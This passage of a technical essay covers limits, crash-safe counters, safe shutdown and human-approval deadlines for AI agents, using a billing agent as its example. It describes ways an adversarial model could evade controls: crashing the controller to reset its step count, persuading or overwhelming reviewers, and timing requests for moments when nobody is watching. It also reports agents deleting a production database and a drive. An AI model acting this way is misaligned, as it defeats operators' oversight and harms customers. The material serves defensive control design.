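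Bhardwaj and colleagues allow repairs because a mistake in one task sometimes becomes apparent only during a later one, and because the operator can know in advance how many attempts repairs could add. Each permitted repair round adds one more full set of attempts to the worst case. The software caps the number of rounds, R, because a large value would make the bound too high to be useful.

They do not claim to have settled the general question. In Petri nets, a standard mathematical model of processes, restoring a used-up budget corresponds to a "reset arc". No algorithm can decide for every net with reset arcs whether the process will always complete properly, although termination alone remains decidable. The (R + 1) formula gives an operator the number needed before the run starts.

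For the billing job, the choice depends on what happens when a task runs twice. Repeating task A is harmless because it only reads documents. But restarting A also restarts B, which issues credits, so a careless repair would credit the customer twice. Wei similarly notes that retries are safe for a task that reads data but may not be for one that writes it. If the company allows repairs, B should check for an existing credit before it issues or corrects one.

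### Keeping the count through a crash

The nine-line loop stores its step count in memory. If the controller crashes in step 11 and another program restarts it, the count begins again at zero and the agent gets 12 more steps. A run that crashes in step 11 every time will never end. Under the adversarial model assumption, the model might cause the crash itself, by returning a reply that crashes the controller or running a command that kills it.

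The controller should therefore keep the count on disk, where the agent cannot write to it, and update it before querying the model. If the controller crashes between the update and the query, the run loses one step it never used. If it updated the count after the query instead, a crash during the query would leave that step uncounted, and a series of such crashes would never use up the budget.

Bhardwaj and colleagues count repair rounds from their log, and the controller writes the entry for a new round before it restarts any task. To check whether this mattered, they replaced the log with a counter in memory. The test written to catch the change never finished, rather than failing, because the run kept repairing itself.

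Read literally, their published procedure for a single loop is less careful. It sets the attempt counter to zero at the start and logs an attempt only after the success check, so a crash during an attempt would leave no record of that attempt.

The controller must be able to use the record when it restarts. In an early version of the same software, a crashed run left a log that was intact but couldn't be opened, because the software saved the information needed to open it only at the end of a run.

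The deadline has to survive a restart too. A monotonic clock may reset to zero when the machine reboots, so the controller should also store the date and time by which the run must end. If the machine never comes back up, a program on another machine has to find runs past their deadline and record a declared failure for them.

Users usually type "continue" after a run has ended. End states are final, so the message has to start a new run with its own budget, and the old run remains a declared failure. If the controller instead reset the old run's count to zero, that run could take 24 or 36 steps despite its limit of 12. The new run should begin by checking what the old one did, including whether it issued the credit.

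The guarantee then covers each run, and the total for the customer's case depends on how often someone continues it. A customer who types "continue" five times has allowed up to 72 steps. That is reasonable if a person decides each time. But if a script sends "continue" whenever a run ends in BUDGET_SPENT, the script is a loop and needs its own limit. The company could allow three runs per case, or 36 steps in total.

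| Event | Which run continues | What happens to the step count |
|---|---|---|
| The controller crashes and restarts | The same run | It resumes from the stored value |
| A manager approves a waiting action | The same run | It resumes from the stored value |
| A user types "continue" after BUDGET_SPENT | A new run | It starts at zero, and the case uses one of its permitted runs |
| A job queue reruns a failed job | A new run | It starts at zero, and the case uses one of its permitted runs |

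### Finding loops without a limit

An engineer who inherits an agent system can search its code for missing limits. IAL-Scan, the tool behind the survey of 6,549 repositories by Hou and colleagues, automates part of this search. (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop".) It works in several stages:

1. It reads a project's Python code and translates the terms of eight agent frameworks into a common description of model calls, tool calls, stored messages and limits.
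2. It draws a graph of how these lead to one another. This includes connections that do not look like loops in the code, such as a framework setting that sends every tool result back to the model.
3. It finds the cycles in the graph that repeat a costly action or keep adding to the stored text.
4. For each cycle, it checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A turn limit on an inner agent does not count if an outer loop can keep calling that agent, and neither does an exit that depends on what the model replies.
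5. A language model, GPT-5.5, removes candidates that look harmless.

The fourth stage produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model narrowed them to 74, which the researchers reviewed by hand. They confirmed 68, a precision of 91.9 per cent. The six false alarms were cycles with a real limit that the tool had failed to recognize, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

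The confirmed cases fall into six patterns:

| Pattern | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error without a limit | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective limit | 9 |
| Messages that trigger the agent again without a limit | 7 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 |

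The most common pattern is a retry loop with no limit, which is easy to write by accident. In the LiteRAG project, the code asks a model for a plan and tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails, the code discards the error and asks again until a plan parses, so a model that always returns malformed plans keeps the loop running forever. An assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar fault. When the model returns an empty reply, the code adds a request for "a real output" to the conversation and queries the model again.

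To look for unbounded loops that IAL-Scan had missed, Hou and colleagues gave the same 264 projects to a coding agent and a directly prompted language model, then reviewed the results. They found seven more. But they had chosen those projects because IAL-Scan had already found candidates there, so nobody knows how many loops it missed in the other 6,285 repositories.

The language model also makes the results less stable. The first four stages gave the same 340 candidates each time, but three complete runs found 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases. With other models as the filter, the number ranged from 41 to 54. An engineer who has time to review more false alarms could skip the filter and read all the candidates.

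IAL-Scan does not cover other programming languages or frameworks, and it handles custom schedulers poorly. It does not look for loops that have a proper limit but do useless work until they reach it. It would not report a single hung call, because that is not a cycle. Because the tool reads code without running it, it also cannot measure whether a declared time limit takes effect. The loop that ran for 300 seconds had a working limit on its number of attempts, so it would probably have passed.

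## Stopping safely when the budget runs out

Ending a run on time lets the controller stop the program, but it doesn't recall a credit request already sent or unlock an account the agent has locked. The company also needs a safe state, a condition of the outside world in which the agent can stop without further harm.

Suppose the billing system is slow and each of the agent's steps takes 20 seconds. In step 9, 175 seconds into the run, the controller sends a request to credit the customer with $40. The 180-second limit for work expires before a reply arrives, so the controller stops waiting. The log doesn't show whether the customer received the credit.

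### Why a timeout leaves the outcome unknown

At least three different events could explain the missing reply:

| What happened | Credit at 180 seconds | Credit later | Result of sending the request again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request got lost on the way | No | No | One credit |
| The billing system issued the credit, but its reply got lost | Yes | Yes | Two credits |
| The request is still waiting in a queue | No | Yes | Two credits |

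All three cases look the same to the controller, so recording the call as "failed" is a guess. If the guess is wrong and the model requests the credit again, the credit may be issued twice. A longer timeout makes the guess right more often, but no finite timeout can guarantee that it is right.

The proofs by Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this problem because they cover only an agent that works on files in a folder. A billing agent changes systems that the controller can reach only by sending messages, so its builder has to plan for lost replies.

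### Resolving an unknown outcome

The simplest remedy is to query the billing system for the credit. If the credit is there, the request succeeded, provided it carried a reference number that distinguishes its credit from one a colleague issued. If the credit isn't there, the request may still be in a queue. The controller can give each request an expiry time, after which the billing system must discard it. If a query after that time finds no credit, the request will not produce one.

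An idempotency key makes it safe to send the request again. An operation is idempotent if performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once, as with reading a contract. Issuing a credit is not naturally idempotent, so the controller attaches a unique key to the request. The billing system stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the system returns the stored result instead of issuing a second credit. The customer then ends up with a single credit in every row of the table.

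The controller, not the model, should create the key and save it to disk before sending the request, so that the key survives a crash. Wei points out that retrying a step that involves a model may produce a different result. The model might request $40 the first time and $41 the second, and if the second request had a new key, the customer would receive $81. The key should therefore identify the purpose of the request, such as "correct the overcharge on this invoice", and the billing system should reject any request that reuses a key with a different amount.

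A database transaction groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. This would prevent a credit without a notification, but the transaction would have to span the billing system and the mail server, which are separate. Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga* explains that such a transaction needs a shared lock, which is resource-intensive and can be impossible to obtain when the network fails. Network failure is also a common reason for a missing reply, so this remedy may be unavailable when the company needs it. Even within one database, the reply confirming the transaction can get lost. The controller can then rule out a half-done change, but it still can't determine whether the changes happened.

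If the agent has completed only part of the work, the controller can try to make up for that part with compensating actions. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) developed this approach in *Sagas* for long database transactions that delayed shorter ones. They split a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions "amend a partial execution".

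Amending is weaker than undoing because each short transaction takes effect at once, and other people can act on its result before the saga ends. If the billing agent credits the wrong amount and notifies the customer, the company can reverse the credit and send a correction, but the customer may already have spent the money.

Compensation is also risky when the outcome is unknown. If the controller charged the customer $40 to cancel a credit that never went through, she would lose another $40 on top of the original overcharge. A safer request is "void the credit with this key", which has no effect if the credit doesn't exist and blocks it if it arrives later. But the billing system may not respond to this request either. Software can retry a compensating action until it works, but it can't guarantee success within a fixed time.

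The list of end states therefore needs one more entry:

| End state | Trigger | Message to the customer | Operator's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| OUTCOME_UNKNOWN | A limit ended the run while a requested change had no confirmed result | "We are checking whether a credit has reached your account." | Find the request by its key and settle it before allowing another run |

The controller should test for this state before BUDGET_SPENT. It can always declare the state truthfully, because the trigger depends only on the controller's own log and not on a response from the billing system. Until someone settles the request, the controller should refuse any other credit for that invoice, including one from a new run that the customer starts by typing "continue".

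### Choosing a default action

The default action is what the controller does by itself when the budget runs out. There are four main choices:

| Default action | Billing example | When it is a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Deny: start nothing new | Send no more credit requests | The refused action would have protected someone |
| Hold: keep things as they are for a person | Mark the invoice as disputed and pause payment reminders | The hold does harm, or nobody ever lifts it |
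| Undo: run compensating actions | Void a credit for the wrong amount | The outcome is unknown, or others have relied on the change |
| Reduced mode: continue with a simpler, fixed procedure | Keep sending ordinary invoices while automatic corrections are off | The simpler procedure is unsafe or useless by itself |

One run may need several of these. For the missing reply in step 9, the controller should deny further credits and hold the invoice. It should not undo anything, since the credit may be correct and may not exist. (The same choices come up when a person fails to answer a request for approval.)

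In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder made the classic case for "fail-safe defaults", under which a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a system usually blocks a legitimate user, who complains, so the mistake is soon found. If the system instead allows everything except what a rule forbids, a mistake lets someone in, and nobody may notice.

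Two incidents cited by Bhardwaj and colleagues show the danger of relying on prohibitions. In July 2025, an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, although it had acknowledged an instruction not to touch production. In the other incident, an agent clearing a project's cache deleted an entire drive while running in a mode that required no confirmation. A controller that allowed only listed actions on listed files would have blocked both deletions, unless someone had listed them.

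Denial covers actions that have not started, but the builder must also plan for the controller failing. In *Fail-Stop Processors* (1983), Schlichting and Schneider described an idealized computer that halts when it fails, before it can make a wrong change. Other computers can detect that it has halted and read what it saved in stable storage. For an agent, this means the controller should stop when it detects an internal error, another program should detect that it has stopped, and the log should be on a disk which that program can read.

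Real computers can also become slow without halting. Fetzer and Cristian addressed this in the 1990s with fail-aware systems, in which a service signals its clients when it can no longer keep its usual guarantee, so they can switch to a safe behaviour. OUTCOME_UNKNOWN has the same purpose. The controller normally reports whether the credit went through. When it cannot, it reports OUTCOME_UNKNOWN so that no other program treats a missing reply as a refusal.

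### When halting is dangerous

Sometimes stopping does more harm than continuing. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, uses a smart insulin pump as an example in its guide to human oversight. The guide focuses on wrong doses, but a pump that stops can also be dangerous, because pump users generally have no long-acting insulin in their bodies and can become seriously ill within hours. If the software that adjusts the dose reaches its limit, a better default than stopping the pump is a reduced mode in which simple code delivers a background dose that a doctor set beforehand. This keeps the pump working after the agent loop ends, as the bounded guarantee requires it to.

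The billing agent can create a smaller version of this problem. Suppose it locks the customer's account before issuing a credit, so no colleague can change the invoice at the same time. If the run ends before the agent unlocks the account, the customer can't place an order. Denying all further actions would make this worse, because unlocking the account is an action.

The builder therefore has to establish a further property:

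Wherever a limit can end the work, fixed code must be able to reach a safe state within the wind-down reserve, regardless of what the model replies.

The billing agent's reserve is 60 seconds. The shutdown code must not depend on the model, because an adversarial model could use its last reply to lock another account. The code must also handle an outside system that doesn't answer.

To check that an agent can stop safely, the builder can go through its tools and ask what would remain if the run ended before, during or after each call. Reading a contract leaves nothing to clean up. If the run ends while the agent is sending an email, it may be unclear whether the email was sent. If the agent has locked an account, the controller must unlock it, and the system that holds the lock may be down.

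A lock that expires by itself solves this last problem. If the billing system releases every lock after ten minutes, the account becomes usable again even if the controller and its network connection have failed. The state at the deadline is then safe as long as ten minutes without access does the customer no serious harm.

The controller can also avoid starting a change too late. A credit request may take up to 20 seconds, so the controller should send none after 160 of the 180 seconds allowed for work. This cut-off would have prevented the request at 175 seconds, but it cannot prevent every unknown outcome, because a reply to an earlier request can also get lost. Shortening the timeout to the time left is safe only for calls that read data.

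If the agent cannot reach a safe state after some action, it should not take that action under a budget that can run out halfway through. The builder can move the action into ordinary code that runs to completion, or require a person to be present.

### The wind-down reserve

The reserve comes out of the declared total. With W for the total and r for the reserve, Bhardwaj and colleagues write

(W − r) + r = W

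The billing agent's 240-second limit is made up of 180 seconds of work and 60 seconds reserved for a safe stop. Because the reserve doesn't change the total, every proof that uses W still holds. If the controller instead allowed 240 seconds of work and then granted extra time for a safe stop, the agent could run past its declared limit. The final success check remains the exception and can extend the run to 260 seconds.

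The controller can spend the reserve as follows, if the check has not passed:

| Action | Longest time | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Save a basic failure report to disk | 5 s | The outside program that finds overdue runs takes over |
| Unlock the account | 10 s | The lock expires by itself |
| Look for the credit by its key | 20 s | The end state is OUTCOME_UNKNOWN |
| Send the customer the standard message | 10 s | The operator contacts her |

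These actions take at most 45 seconds, which leaves a margin of 15.

A wind-down that hangs must not change the end state. When work stops with a credit unresolved, the controller saves OUTCOME_UNKNOWN in the basic report as the default end state. If the lookup shows whether the credit went through, the controller changes the state to BUDGET_SPENT and adds the answer to the message. If the lookup hangs or the controller crashes, OUTCOME_UNKNOWN remains. In the engine built by Bhardwaj and colleagues, a wind-down that hangs, fails or produces nothing also leaves the end state unchanged, though it uses up the reserve.

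Their wind-down differs from the one above because it gives the agent a turn to describe what it did. This summary can be useful, but a safe stop can't depend on it, since the model may write anything or nothing. The controller should carry out its own actions first, then request the summary with all tools switched off.

The summary also affects the step count. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' engine, a wind-down turn does not count as an attempt because no success check follows it. For the billing agent, a summary after step 12 would be a thirteenth step. The company should either reserve one of the 12 steps for the summary or omit the summary.

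Even a simple rule for the size of the reserve needs a test. Bhardwaj and colleagues require the reserve, r, to be less than half of the limit, W, but their software capped it at half of W, rounded down. For a limit of 60 seconds, this allowed a reserve of 30 seconds when the largest valid one was 29. No run exceeded its total, but the software did not meet a condition of their proof. Their test accepted the wrong value because they had based the test on the code. A referee found the error by trying the values of W one after another.

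In their engine, an operator's kill switch skips the wind-down, on the grounds that someone who uses it wants the run to stop at once. Every run that ends at a limit gets a wind-down, including one that has stopped making progress. For the billing agent, skipping the wind-down could leave the account locked and the credit unresolved. A separate recovery program should then read the log, unlock the account and look for the credit. The company could also provide an ordinary stop button that runs the wind-down, and keep the kill switch for an agent that is doing harm.

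### What a failure report contains

An operator who receives only "BUDGET_SPENT" has to reconstruct the run before doing anything about it. A useful report contains:

- the end state, the limit that ended the work and the step at which it did so
- each confirmed change, with its reference number
- each change whose outcome is unknown, with its idempotency key
- anything the agent still holds, such as a lock, and when it expires
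- the reason the success check last gave for rejecting the work
- what the agent had established so far, and the document that supports it

The controller can use its own log to write every item except the last. It should save these facts as the run proceeds, so that a crash leaves a nearly complete report. Bhardwaj and colleagues also record the report's filename in the log entry for the halt, so that anyone reading the log can find the report.

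Without a report, the next run may repeat the same failure. Suppose an invoice has 30 lines and the agent checks two lines per step. With a budget of 12 steps, it checks 24 lines and stops. If it leaves no record, the next run starts at line 1 and checks the same 24 lines. Every run stops within its budget, as guaranteed, but repeating the run will never correct the invoice. If the first run leaves a report that lists those 24 lines as checked, the second run needs only three steps for the rest and has nine left for the credit and the email.

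If the model misread the contract in the first run, the report can pass that mistake on to the second. The report should separate the facts recorded by the controller from the model's conclusions, and the new run should check those conclusions against the source documents before it changes anything. Checking them takes some steps, but usually fewer than starting again.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

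Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, also refers to stopping in a safe state. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to intervene in its operation and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that "allows the system to come to a ..." (paragraph 4(e)).

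The requirement does not apply yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadline. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these dates:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
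| High-risk because of the product rules that cover it (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Most systems already in service on the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Many software agents will fall outside Article 14. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and Annex III lists eight high-risk areas, including employment, essential services and law enforcement. An agent that corrects overcharges on ordinary invoices probably isn't high-risk. But another law firm, Hogan Lovells, warns that under the Commission's draft guidelines a general-purpose agent could count as high-risk if its documentation does not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

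For an agent it covers, Article 14 does not define "safe state", set a time for reaching one, or mention requests that other systems have already received. AESIA's non-binding guide interprets paragraph 4(e) as requiring a mechanism or procedure for deactivating the system. The paragraph's wording seems to require more than that, because deactivating the billing agent would not unlock the account. The guide also refers to a technical standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, which was still in development in December 2025.

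Paragraph 4(e) covers a person interrupting the system, so it doesn't directly apply to a step budget running out, but the same wind-down code can handle both cases. The kill switch is harder to reconcile with the text, because it skips the wind-down and the law calls for a halt in a safe state. The builder of a high-risk agent should be able to show either that the recovery program reaches a safe state after the kill switch is used, or that the agent was never in an unsafe one.

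## Handing over to a person who may not answer

Suppose company policy requires a manager to approve any credit over $100, and in step 7 the billing agent requests one for $140. The controller pauses the run and messages the manager, who is on holiday. The step count stays at 7, so the limit of 12 never takes effect. The run will end only if the manager eventually answers, which is a liveness property again.

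The graph theorem by Bhardwaj and colleagues excludes this case by requiring that no task ends in PAUSE. The researchers describe termination as "a statement about the machine's work". That condition is reasonable for a theorem, but the customer has to wait whether the delay comes from a machine or a manager. To promise her that the process will end, the builder has to include the manager's time in the bound, as Wei does by adding a time limit to every task that waits for a person.

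### A deadline, a default and a limit on extensions

Before the run starts, the builder sets a deadline D for each answer, a default action if no answer arrives by D, and the largest number of extensions, E, that the manager may grant. The proof can then allow for any answer from the manager, or none, as it does for the model.

Suppose the agent uses its 240 seconds on a long invoice without finishing. The controller requests an extension of another 240 seconds and waits up to four hours. The manager agrees in the last minute, and the agent uses the whole extension and still fails. The worst case is

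240 s + 4 h + 240 s = 4 h 8 min.

(The success check can add 20 seconds to each period of work, so a careful promise would be 4 hours 9 minutes.)

If the controller may send at most Q requests to people, for approvals and extensions together, the general bound is

(E + 1) × W + Q × D

where W is the time limit for one period of work. Q needs its own cap. Without one, an adversarial model could request an approval in each of its 12 steps, and the waits alone could take 48 hours.

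Several details can break the bound:

- Forwarding the request to a second manager must not restart the four hours. Otherwise, two managers with automatic forwarding could pass it back and forth forever.
- The deadline has to name its clock. Four working hours from 4 p.m. on a Friday, in an office open from nine to five, end at noon on Monday, 68 hours later.
- A late answer cannot reopen a run that has ended. If the manager clicks "approve" a minute after the deadline, the controller should tell her that the run is over and offer whatever new run the case still allows.

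The agent should also be in a safe state before the wait begins. The billing system releases an account lock after ten minutes, so a run that relied on the lock would lose it long before the manager answered. The controller should unlock the account before waiting, then reread the invoice before acting on the approval, because a colleague may have issued the credit in the meantime.

### Why an extension needs its own budget

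An extension should start a new run, as a customer's "continue" does. Resetting the step counter would let a run exceed its 12-step limit, and an auditor could not tell an approved extension from a fault that had reset the counter.

The new run has its own limit of 12 steps and 240 seconds, and its log records which manager allowed it. The controller's stored count of extensions left for the case falls from one to zero. As in the proof for repair rounds, the number of steps left can rise only when the number of extensions left falls, so the case can use at most 24 steps.

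An approval is different because it adds no work to the budget. When the manager approves the $140 credit, the same run continues from step 7 with five steps left.

Not even the manager should be able to raise E during a case. If she wants the agent to try a third time, she can open a new case, and the company can give the customer a new date. Wei applies a similar rule to plans, which never change while they are in force.

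### How a lane-keeping car hands over to its driver

Carmakers have a harder version of this problem, because a moving car cannot wait four hours for an answer. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without driver input. When the system reaches something it cannot handle, such as a motorway exit or missing lane markings, it issues a "transition demand" for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't, it performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre".

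| Stage | Lane-keeping system | Billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A visual signal with a sound or vibration | A message to the manager |
| Reminder | A stronger warning within 4 seconds | A message to a second manager after two hours |
| Time to answer | At least 10 seconds | Four hours |
| No answer | The car brakes to a standstill with its hazard lights on | The controller starts no more work and holds the invoice for a colleague |
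| Afterwards | The system stays off until a new engine start | Any further work needs a new run |

The regulation has the manoeuvre start "earliest 10 s" after the demand, which protects the driver's time to respond, but that paragraph sets no latest time. An agent's deadline has to give the manager her full four hours and also let the customer know when the wait will end.

For events known in advance, the regulation does imply an upper limit. The system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. The billing company can schedule its requests in the same way. If it has promised the customer an outcome by 5 p.m., and an extension takes four minutes after a four-hour wait, the controller must send the request by 12:56 p.m.

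The system also monitors whether the driver is able to respond. It must issue a transition demand if she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt. If it hasn't detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds, it must warn her and then issue a transition demand within 15 seconds. A company could likewise check that a manager is on duty before the agent starts work that may need one, and apply the default immediately if nobody is.

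The two cases differ in several ways. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, so the system has to keep driving during the handover, whereas the billing controller can pause by not starting another step. A stationary car is usually safer than one with nobody in control, but stopping an agent may leave a credit unresolved or an account locked. The driver can see the road, while the manager knows only what is in the request and the company's records. The driver also takes over the whole task of driving one car, whereas the manager may have dozens of agents waiting and usually answers one question before handing the task back.

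These rules come from the version in force since 4 January 2023. The regulation dates from January 2021, according to United Nations treaty records. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* reports that the 2023 amendments raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes and the minimum risk manoeuvre. GlobalAutoRegs also reports a 2026 proposal to amend this regulation and ten others as part of a review of their fitness for automated driving, so the text may change again.

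### What the request should contain

A manager who receives only "Approve extension?" has to investigate the case or guess. For the long invoice, a request could contain:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| State reached | "The agent checked 18 of 30 lines, then ran out of time." |
| Actions taken | "It has issued no credit and sent no email. The account is unlocked." |
| Options | "Start a second run of up to 240 seconds, finish by hand, or close the case." |
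| Default | "If nobody answers, no second run will start. The invoice will go to a colleague, with payment reminders paused." |
| Deadline | "2:30 p.m. today" |

The controller should fill in the facts from its own log, because an adversarial model could write a persuasive request for a bad action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that reviews the coding agent's commands on the same principle. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. A human reviewer can read the model's explanation, as long as the request labels it as the model's and keeps it separate from the log.

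An approval should cover one exact action. OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on a user's computer, shows the command with its arguments, the folder it would run in and the agent's identity, according to its documentation. A request to approve a credit should likewise show the invoice, the amount and the idempotency key. If the model changes $140 to $150 after the approval, the controller has to send a new request, which counts toward Q.

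### How many requests people can answer

Suppose the billing agent handles 2,000 runs a day, 8 per cent of them need a person, and each request takes six minutes:

2,000 × 0.08 × 6 min = 960 min = 16 hours

Two reviewers working eight hours each would have just enough time to answer all 160 requests if they took no breaks and the requests arrived evenly. If the share rose to 10 per cent, there would be 200 requests a day and about 40 would go unanswered, so the default action would apply to one request in five.

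The deadline makes the timing matter too. In four hours, two reviewers can answer

2 × 240 min ÷ 6 min = 80 requests.

If the company runs all its invoices overnight, 160 requests will be waiting at 9 a.m. With a deadline of 1 p.m., half will expire, even though the reviewers could get through all of them in a full day. The company could spread out the runs, extend the deadline or add reviewers. It could also have the reviewers spend three minutes on each request instead of six, but then they might stop reading the requests properly.

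### How carefully people approve

The best recent figures on approvals come from Anthropic. An early post reported that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. Anthropic had an interest in showing that people review badly, because in August 2026 it began replacing most of Claude Code's approval prompts with an automated check called auto mode.

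Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

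The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. But this is less likely to explain the decline during a session, because the environment was equally artificial at the start. A billing reviewer with 80 requests a day would reach the fiftieth after five hours. Her performance might decline less than the testers' did, since she spends six minutes on each request, but the company shouldn't assume this.

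Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, and that 62 per cent of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

People seem to look harder at larger decisions. Users rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual commands. Some of the rejected plans may have been requests for changes, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command. Still, the difference is a good reason to send the manager one request covering the whole correction, with the invoice, the contract price and the proposed credit side by side, rather than a separate request for each step.

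A company can also make it harder to approve something without reading it. Under Regulation No. 157, a driver who takes hold of the steering wheel has not taken over until the system confirms that she is attentive, for example by checking where she is looking. Similarly, a company could require a billing manager to type in the contract price instead of clicking a button, which would at least show that she had looked it up.

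Using a second model as the reviewer avoids a long wait for a person, because the controller can give the model a timeout of seconds. But the model can also be wrong. In Anthropic's earlier tests, its automated check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic advises against using the check to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

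### What silence should mean

The choice between refusing, holding and proceeding determines what happens to the customer. It doesn't affect the proof, because all three end the wait at D.

| Silence means | When it fits | Billing example |
|---|---|---|
| No | The action is hard to reverse, and leaving it undone does little harm | The controller doesn't issue the $140 credit |
| Hold | A person has to decide, and the situation would get worse in the meantime | The controller pauses payment reminders on the disputed invoice |
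| Proceed | The action is easy to reverse, and delay costs more than a mistake | The agent drafts a correction for a colleague to review |

A refusal can block one action without ending the run. The controller can return it to the model, which may use its remaining steps for something else. If nobody answers and the run cannot continue without approval, it should end in a separate declared failure state, such as NO_ANSWER, so that the operator knows to check staffing before investigating the agent.

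A hold needs an owner and an end date. If the run ends on time but the invoice stays disputed for a year, the company has only moved the open-ended wait from the agent to the billing system. If refusing an action would be dangerous, as with unlocking a customer's account, that action should be in the fixed shutdown code rather than depend on an approval.

Current products treat silence differently:

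- OpenClaw refuses. If no decision arrives before the timeout, it reports the timeout to the agent as a reason for denial. The example settings in OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* also use "deny" as the fallback.
- Jules, Google's coding agent, proceeds. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, if the user navigates away from a plan, a timer eventually approves it.
- Claude Code in auto mode limits the number of refusals. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, it turns to the user. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the process. A builder who relies on this should have the surrounding controller turn the ended process into a declared failure.

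The argument for proceeding without an answer is that people want to leave an agent working while they do something else. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that with an approval for every command, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". If an agent stops to ask a question at 6 p.m. and nobody replies, it will have done no more work by morning. Jules also works in a virtual machine on a copy of the user's code, so a bad plan will mostly waste time.

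Some arithmetic shows how far this argument goes. Let q be the chance that the person would have refused, L the cost of a wrong action and c the cost of an unnecessary delay. Proceeding costs q × L on average and refusing costs (1 − q) × c, so proceeding is cheaper if

L / c < (1 − q) / q.

With the 3 per cent refusal rate for single commands, the right-hand side is about 32. If a delay costs $5, proceeding is worthwhile as long as a mistake costs less than about $160. With the 39 per cent rate for plans, the right-hand side is only 1.6 and the limit is about $8. The rate for plans is the relevant one for Jules, which approves plans by timer, although its users may reject fewer of them than Claude Code's users do.

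Even the 3 per cent is probably too low a value for q. If people approve most dangerous commands without noticing, they refuse fewer actions than they would after a careful look. Silence is also weaker evidence than a click, since the manager may never have seen the request.

The strongest objection to treating silence as approval is that the model may be adversarial. A model that wants to issue a bad credit can then get it through by requesting it when nobody is watching, or by sending more requests than the reviewers can check before the deadline. Because the model chooses what to ask and when, q can't be used to predict the next request. A builder should therefore let silence mean "proceed" only for a fixed list of actions whose worst outcomes the company could tolerate, and have the controller enforce that list.

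An automatic second review can make it somewhat safer to proceed. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent that criticises and refines every Jules plan that doesn't need a person's approval. Google reports a modest 9.5 per cent reduction in task failures, but that figure doesn't measure how often the critic stops a harmful plan.

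## What users and operators are promised, and how to test it

The bounded guarantee describes the controller, which most people who depend on the billing agent will never see, so each of them needs a promise they can check themselves. The customer wants to hear about her invoice, the operator wants to know what a case can cost, and an auditor wants to know why a run ended.

### The promises, their assumptions and their tests

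Suppose the company allows one request to a manager and one extension per case, and no other reruns. It could then make these promises:

| Promise | Made to | Assumptions | Test that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer or an honest failure notice by 5 p.m. on the next working day | Customer | A program on another machine finds overdue cases, and the mail server accepts messages | Submit a complaint with every agent process switched off, and see whether a notice goes out on time |
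| At most 24 steps per case | Operator | Every step passes through the counter, and the count survives a restart | Use a scripted model that never finishes, and count the queries it receives |
| At most $7.20 per case in model charges | Operator | The vendor enforces the reply limit and keeps to its listed prices | Make every prompt and reply as long as the limits allow, with every permitted retry, and compare the bill |
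| No process occupied for more than 300 seconds at a time | Operator | The scheduler can kill a process, and does so promptly | Make the controller hang |
| A record of the rule that ended each run | Auditor | The agent cannot write to the record, and someone outside holds a copy of its last fingerprint | Change or delete a row in a copy of the record, and see whether the auditor's software notices |

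The customer's deadline has to cover two runs of up to 260 seconds each and a manager's four hours, or about 4 hours 9 minutes in total. If the four hours are working hours, a complaint that arrives late on Monday will have a result by about 1:05 p.m. on Tuesday. Promising a result by 5 p.m. leaves nearly four hours for delays that the controller doesn't count. The most likely one is time in a queue, which isn't counted because the step budget starts only when the run does. The program that finds overdue runs should also look for complaints whose runs haven't started, and send those customers a failure notice at, say, 4:30 p.m.

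A notice that arrives on time still breaks the promise if it is inaccurate, so the tester should compare every message with the test copy of the billing system. For example, "We have not issued a credit" breaks the promise if the credit went through.

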